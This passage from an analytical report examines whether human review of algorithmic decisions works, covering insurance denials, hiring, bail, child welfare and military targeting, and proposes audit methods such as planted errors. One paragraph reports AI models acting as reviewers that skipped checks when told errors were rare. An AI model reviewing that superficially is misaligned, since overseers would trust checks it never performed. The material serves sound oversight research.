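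A successful appeal doesn't prove that the original reviewer was careless, either. The patient's doctor may have sent in a missing test result, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim wasn't worth contesting. Comparing reviewers is more useful. If appeals overturned 80% of one reviewer's denials and 30% of a colleague's on similar cases, a regulator would know to examine the first reviewer's files.

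### The promise that survived

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) explains that federal Medicare standards displace state law on the same subject. Claims that UnitedHealth had denied care unreasonably, or used an unreasonable method, would have required the court to judge matters those standards already govern.

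The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith, depend on a statement in UnitedHealth's plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. The court needs only the documents and the facts to decide whether UnitedHealth kept this promise. The patients can therefore enforce a human-control standard that the insurer wrote itself, even though their claims under state statutes failed.

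An insurer can also rewrite such a sentence. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, advise insurers to make sure their workflows support what their documents promise, and to record the role people play. An insurer could follow this advice by giving its doctors more time or by promising less. If it promised less, a Medicare Advantage patient would have to rely mainly on the federal agency to enforce the federal rules.

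The contract claims have given the plaintiffs access to many of UnitedHealth's records. In March 2026 the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records on the work of its internal AI review board, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the pay, evaluation and discipline of staff who make recommendations on care. It may withhold the source code, the underlying data and the medical guidelines. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. Software overriding doctors could explain the increase, but so could doctors sincerely applying a stricter coverage policy. The records on pay and discipline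 should help distinguish between these explanations.

The case is still far from a verdict. In the *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth is aiming it at the plaintiffs' theory, set out in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 31 December 2026 for the request to certify a class and December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial, but in September the parties had to propose new dates.

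### Review, decide, make

Lawmakers and regulators responded to these practices with rules that differ in what the clinician must do. Under the Medicare Advantage rules as amended for 2024, a plan must base its decision about whether care is medically necessary on the patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it. In February 2024 the Medicare agency, CMS, explained that plans may use software to help make these decisions but may not end a patient's care based only on a predicted length of stay.

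California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025. Several other states passed their own laws that year, and some, including Arizona's and Nebraska's, first applied in 2026.

| Law | What it requires | Would it have forbidden batch sign-off? |
|---|---|---|
| California's older statute | Only a clinician may "deny or modify" | Yes, on the facts alleged against Cigna |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A clinician reviews each denial; the decision rests on the patient's own record | Yes, if nobody consulted the record |
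| California, SB 1120 | A clinician makes the decision, by reviewing and considering the patient's circumstances | Yes |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | The medical director personally reviews the denial and uses independent judgment | Yes |
| Texas, SB 815 | Software may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" | Probably, unless the software only "flagged" claims |
| Maryland, HB 820 | Software may not deny care or replace the clinician's role | Probably, depending on what that role includes |
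| Nebraska, LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Unclear; PxDx may not be AI, and a signature might count as another basis |

A statute's choice of verb matters less than what it requires the clinician to consider, even though "decide" and "make" sound stronger than "review". Cigna could claim that its doctors decided, because a person can decide something without learning anything about it. It is much harder to claim that a doctor considered a patient's history if the doctor never opened the file. SB 1120 therefore improves on the older statute, which already named the right person, mainly by listing what the clinician must consider.

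The requirement to use the patient's own record works well against software like PxDx, which matched codes, or nH Predict, which compares patients with a group. It may work less well against newer AI models that can read a whole medical file and write a denial citing the patient's own test results. Such a denial would rest on individual circumstances even if the doctor who signed it had read none of the file. California's and Arizona's laws handle such denials better because they require the clinician to consider those circumstances. Texas's wording could bar the AI's draft altogether, but that provision does not address how carefully a doctor must read the file.

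These laws restrict denials and generally leave insurers free to automate approvals, so clinicians can spend more time on each of the remaining files.

But state insurance laws like these generally don't apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. Under Tunheim's reasoning, the laws would also give little help to people in Medicare Advantage.

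Traditional Medicare had seldom required approval in advance, but in January 2026 it began piloting the requirement for certain services in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other software to screen requests for these services, which include skin substitutes and some knee operations. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinician works for a business that gains from refusals. The allegations about naviHealth's targets suggest that requiring a qualified person to decide does not remove the pressure to refuse.

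### Evidence and penalties

Patients and regulators have more evidence for challenging a decision than a rejected job applicant or the survivor of a drone strike does. A denial comes in a letter, often with a doctor's name on it, and the patient's own doctor can explain why it is wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for physician Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test. He lost his first appeal, then won before an independent reviewer seven months after the test. Most people wouldn't persist that long over $350. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

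Insurers also measure their reviewers. To manage its staff, Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. The public learned of these figures only because journalists obtained them. An insurer that fears a lawsuit might stop recording review times. If a law required insurers to log which documents each reviewer opened, and for how long, the evidence would depend less on leaks.

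A clinician who signs denials without reading them may also risk losing their professional licence. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court held that the state's medical board could examine an insurance medical director's refusal to approve surgery, because the refusal was a medical decision. Not all other states have taken that view. Where a board has this power, doctors have a personal reason to resist a quota, unlike recruiters who review rankings of job applicants.

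Regulators have been slower than the courts to test these requirements in public. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica, without making a formal finding, that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. CMS said it would use its audits to check whether Medicare Advantage plans followed the 2024 rules. It is unclear whether any regulator has yet penalised an insurer because a clinician failed to review a denial. Maryland did fine Cigna $80,000 and order it to stop automatic "downcoding", according to Becker's *Cigna in the headlines*, but downcoding means paying a doctor's bill at a lower rate, and the case did not depend on a clinician's judgment. The fine was about 3% of what Cigna had expected to save in one year by adding the nerve test to its list.

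## Whether the human check changes decisions

Laws on insurance, hiring and weapons are based on the assumption that a person who checks a machine's output will correct some of its mistakes. Psychologists were testing this assumption in flight simulations by the 1990s, and economists have since studied it in courts and child-protection offices. Reviewers often change the outcome, but they catch errors less reliably than lawmakers assume, and they sometimes replace a good recommendation with a worse decision.

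### Early experiments and Green's review

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias. Students did a simulated flying task that included watching gauges, and some had a computer that told them when a gauge needed attention. The computer was usually right, but it missed some events and gave some wrong advice. When it missed an event, the students who relied on it responded about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. Psychologists call these failures to respond errors of omission. The students with the computer also made errors of commission by following its wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

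In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) compared research like this with what governments asked of overseers in 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials could disregard the software, and ten of those concerned risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Seven called for "meaningful" human input, but none defined it.

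Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also objected that a promise of oversight makes a faulty tool easier to adopt. He proposed that before using any algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after public review.

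Some of the early evidence was more favourable. Green noted that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had overridden many of their tool's errors. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. The early experiments may therefore exaggerate the problem among professionals, although an expert taking part in a study probably has more time and motivation than a reviewer who must clear 300 files in a day.

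### Professionals with a biased adviser

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Beforehand, 528 members of the public had played job and loan applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI adviser, which took account of gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" one, which ignored both.

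Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair adviser and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told those with an adviser which one they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference to how often professionals followed the advice. Those who worked alone favoured women over men. Those with the fair adviser showed no preference between the two, and those with the generic adviser favoured men. The generic adviser also led to discrimination against Italians.

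Yet these professionals often rejected the advice rather than rubber-stamping it. Even when an adviser graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An auditor would have seen frequent disagreement with the software, but its bias still affected the results. The overrides did not improve their choices either, since most participants would have earned more by always following the advice.

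The Commission's summary of the experiment (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The payments were only a few euros and the applicants' main task was arithmetic, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in real hiring. In follow-up interviews, the professionals said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

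### Judges, caseworkers and hiring managers

Field studies avoid artificial settings, but they make it harder to establish who was right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime on release. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to deal with this missing information and applied them to bail decisions in a US city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. A law that requires a judge or a doctor to decide doesn't distinguish between those who improve on an algorithm and those who do worse, and an agency can't tell them apart without measuring their decisions.

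Recommendations can also change what judges do without telling them anything new about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that this happens because a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for their decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on the software's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

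*How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match the software's risk score. When they disagreed with the score, they said that it gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for the context. They did not object to algorithms on principle. The caseworkers made their own decisions, so the software may have had little effect, good or bad.

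In hiring, the same manager can review some applications meaningfully and others only nominally. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*. Most of them believed their software only supported decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who is trained to review every candidate. The manager reads the applications that the software has marked green, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager submitted them.

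### A trial in which oversight helped

The best evidence that people and software can do better together comes from a randomised trial at a child-protection agency in an American county, with a sample of 4,681 (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal to foster care. They looked at it in at least 73% of those decisions.

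Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated about the same share of families as before, but chose more of those in which children were being harmed. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

This result compares people who had the tool with people who didn't. A law that adds a human check to software depends on a different comparison, between people with the software and the software alone. For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided by itself. Grimon and Mills estimated that the teams would probably have done better than such a group, but this estimate rests on modelling, not random assignment.

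Several features of the agency may explain its success. The score used only past records, while the workers also knew what the caller had just reported. The Joint Research Centre's professionals, by contrast, had the same facts about each applicant as their AI adviser, so they had little to add except their own preferences. The social workers also understood what the score was based on, discussed each family as a group and wrote down the main points. The gains came mostly in complicated cases. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them focus on what had changed.

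### Seconds per target

The public has allegations and denials about AI in military targeting, but no experiments or review logs. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender (SiliconANGLE, *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza*, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), the officers alleged that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and listed as many as 37,000 people as possible targets. They also alleged that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate, and that the officers spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the person was a man. One source said "20 seconds for each target", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

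If the accuracy figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of them, because a man the software had wrongly identified as a militant would pass.

The army denied using AI to create kill lists and said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. It also described the software as a tool for managing intelligence, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. The two sides' accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require independent examinations that its officers then skip. Logs of who checked each name, for how long and against what evidence would help settle the question, but the army has not published any.

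Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 raised a similar concern with American lawmakers. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, because faster targeting leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern covered software that only recommends targets as well as weapons that select their own.

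The February strike on the Iranian school, which Kevin Baker blamed on old data in Maven, has become the main example in this debate. Missiles hit the school, in the town of Minab, though reports of the death toll range from 150 to 175. The cause is less certain. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Nobody has published how long an officer examined the target, or whether that officer could see how old the information was.

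The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike, but that the regional command had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. A second program could catch an outdated record by comparing it with recent images, but it will probably repeat the mistake if it draws on the same old database.

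### The moral crumple zone

A person who oversees an automated system can take the blame for its failure because they are the nearest human, even though they had little power to prevent it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside.

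Real cases are often less clear-cut. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so the driver had some power to prevent the crash. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter their complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew in each car from two people to one, so one person had to spend hours watching a machine that seldom needed help.

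Human-control standards can make a person responsible without giving that person the means to do the job. If an officer at Minab approved a target from an outdated record, punishing the officer would not update the record. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for those institutions, recommends that failures lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating".

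But reviewers who can never be held at fault have less reason to be careful. An investigator could separate the reviewer's fault from the organisation's by giving the same file to 20 of the reviewer's colleagues, with the same time and information. If 18 of them notice the error, the reviewer was probably careless. If only two do, the organisation designed a job that most competent people would fail at.

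### Why the override rate misleads

The simplest measure of a human check is how often reviewers overrule the software. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses it to judge whether oversight of six welfare systems exists only in name, and the EDPS lists it as a possible performance measure. A reviewer who has never overruled the software in 100,000 cases deserves a closer look, but other override rates are hard to interpret without knowing which cases the software got wrong.

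Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides the 20 wrong decisions. A second reviewer overrides 20 decisions picked at random, and a third approves everything.

| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer | Reviewer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 0.4 on average | 0 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 0 | 19.6 on average | 0 |
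| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | 39.2 on average | 20 |

The random reviewer has the same override rate as the perfect one but catches only 2% of the errors and leaves almost twice as many wrong decisions as no review would. An organisation that knew its regulator was watching the override rate could produce this result by telling staff to overturn one case in fifty.

### Planting errors

An enforcer can get a better measure by slipping files with known errors into the reviewers' work. If it plants 60 errors and the reviewers catch 12, the catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. A reviewer who overrides 2% of files at random would catch about one of the 60, so these reviewers are doing some real checking, but they miss most of the errors. A smaller test would be much less informative, since catching two errors out of ten would give an interval of about 6%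 to 51%.

Testing reviewers on the software's natural errors would take longer than planting errors. At an error rate of 2%, 3,000 ordinary cases contain about 60 errors, and somebody would first have to find them. The EDPS recommends regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly people respond, provided the tests do not affect anyone's real case. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

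The enforcer also needs to count the correct decisions that reviewers reverse, since these can outweigh the errors they catch, as in the Article 14 example. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines the two counts with a formula from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise:

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and *F* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer changes. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If a reviewer corrects 20% of the errors and changes 20% of the correct decisions, *d′* is 0, which means the reviewer can't tell errors from correct decisions. If the reviewer corrects 20% of the errors but changes only 2% of the correct decisions, *d′* is −0.84 − (−2.05), or about 1.2.

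A careful reviewer may still catch few of the software's errors. When the software is wrong in 2% of cases, its correct decisions outnumber its errors by 49 to 1. If missing an error is as bad as reversing a correct decision, a reviewer should override only on evidence that is at least 49 times as likely to appear when the software is wrong as when it is right. If missing an error is ten times as bad, that threshold falls to 4.9. An insurer and a patient would disagree about how bad each mistake is, so a regulator that sets a target for catching errors has to decide whose assessment to use.

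Tests with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 participants looked for eight defects planted in a data analysis. Five were visible in the text, but participants could detect the other three only by checking a claim against its evidence. A test for insurance reviewers should include errors like those three, such as a well-written denial that contradicts a test result on page 40 of the patient's file.

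People also miss more errors when errors are rare, a problem *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes for tests of this kind. If an enforcer plants 60 errors among 300 ordinary files, almost one file in five is wrong and reviewers will soon become suspicious. Spreading the 60 over 3,000 files raises the error rate only from 2% to about 4%. The enforcer should also choose the files and dates itself, because a manager who knows when the test will happen can tell staff to be careful that week.

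Reviewers' beliefs about the software matter too. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with AI models as the reviewers. When the models were told that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true figure was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true figure, they looked something up in all 40. People may react less strongly, but an enforcer should still ask what an organisation tells its reviewers about the software's accuracy.

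A different test measures how much the software influences reviewers. An enforcer could show the same files to two groups of reviewers, with the software's recommendation reversed for one group. If reviewers reject 85% of applicants when the software recommends rejection, but only 25% of the same applicants when it recommends approval, the recommendation has changed the result for 60% of them. This would help a court decide whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score, or help a New York regulator decide how much weight an employer gives to a ranking.

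### Time, information, workload and the power to refuse

Sometimes an enforcer cannot plant errors, for instance in a military operation or in decisions made years ago, and has to examine the conditions under which people worked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides these conditions into what overseers need in order to notice a problem and what they need in order to act on it. An organisation can fake any of these conditions if the enforcer relies on a single figure.

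| Condition | Usual evidence | How an organisation could game it | What is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Average time a file was open | Leave files open on the screen | Time spent on the cases that people refused, with activity in the file |
| Information | List of documents opened | Open them all automatically, or supply a summary that the software wrote | Whether reviewers notice a contradiction in an original document |
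| Workload | Cases per named reviewer | Add the names of staff who review nothing | Total cases compared with paid hours of review |
| Power to refuse | A job description and an override button | Make overriding slow or bad for a career | What happened to past overrides and the people who made them |

Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim was plainly too short, but a longer average may prove little. Suppose a hiring manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 candidates marked green and three seconds on each of 180 marked red. The average is just over a minute, which might look acceptable, but 90% of the candidates got almost no review. The enforcer should therefore look at the times for rejected candidates separately.

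Payroll records can show that reported review times are false. A company that reports six minutes of review for each of 3,000 cases is claiming 300 hours of work. If it paid for only 100 hours of review, its reviewers averaged at most two minutes per case, whatever the software logged. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during reviews. Setting that maximum still requires an estimate of how long a proper review takes, and the organisation has an incentive to make the estimate low.

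Reviewers can lose the power to refuse without any change in the written rules. If approving a recommendation takes one click but overriding it takes a 15-minute form, a reviewer with six minutes for each file will fall behind with every override. Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes overriding harder, though the British regulator recommends logging those reasons so that auditors can study them. An organisation could remove the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals. The EDPS recommends that operators be able to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal". An enforcer can check for reprisals by comparing the later pay, workload and promotions of people who have halted the system with those of colleagues who never did.
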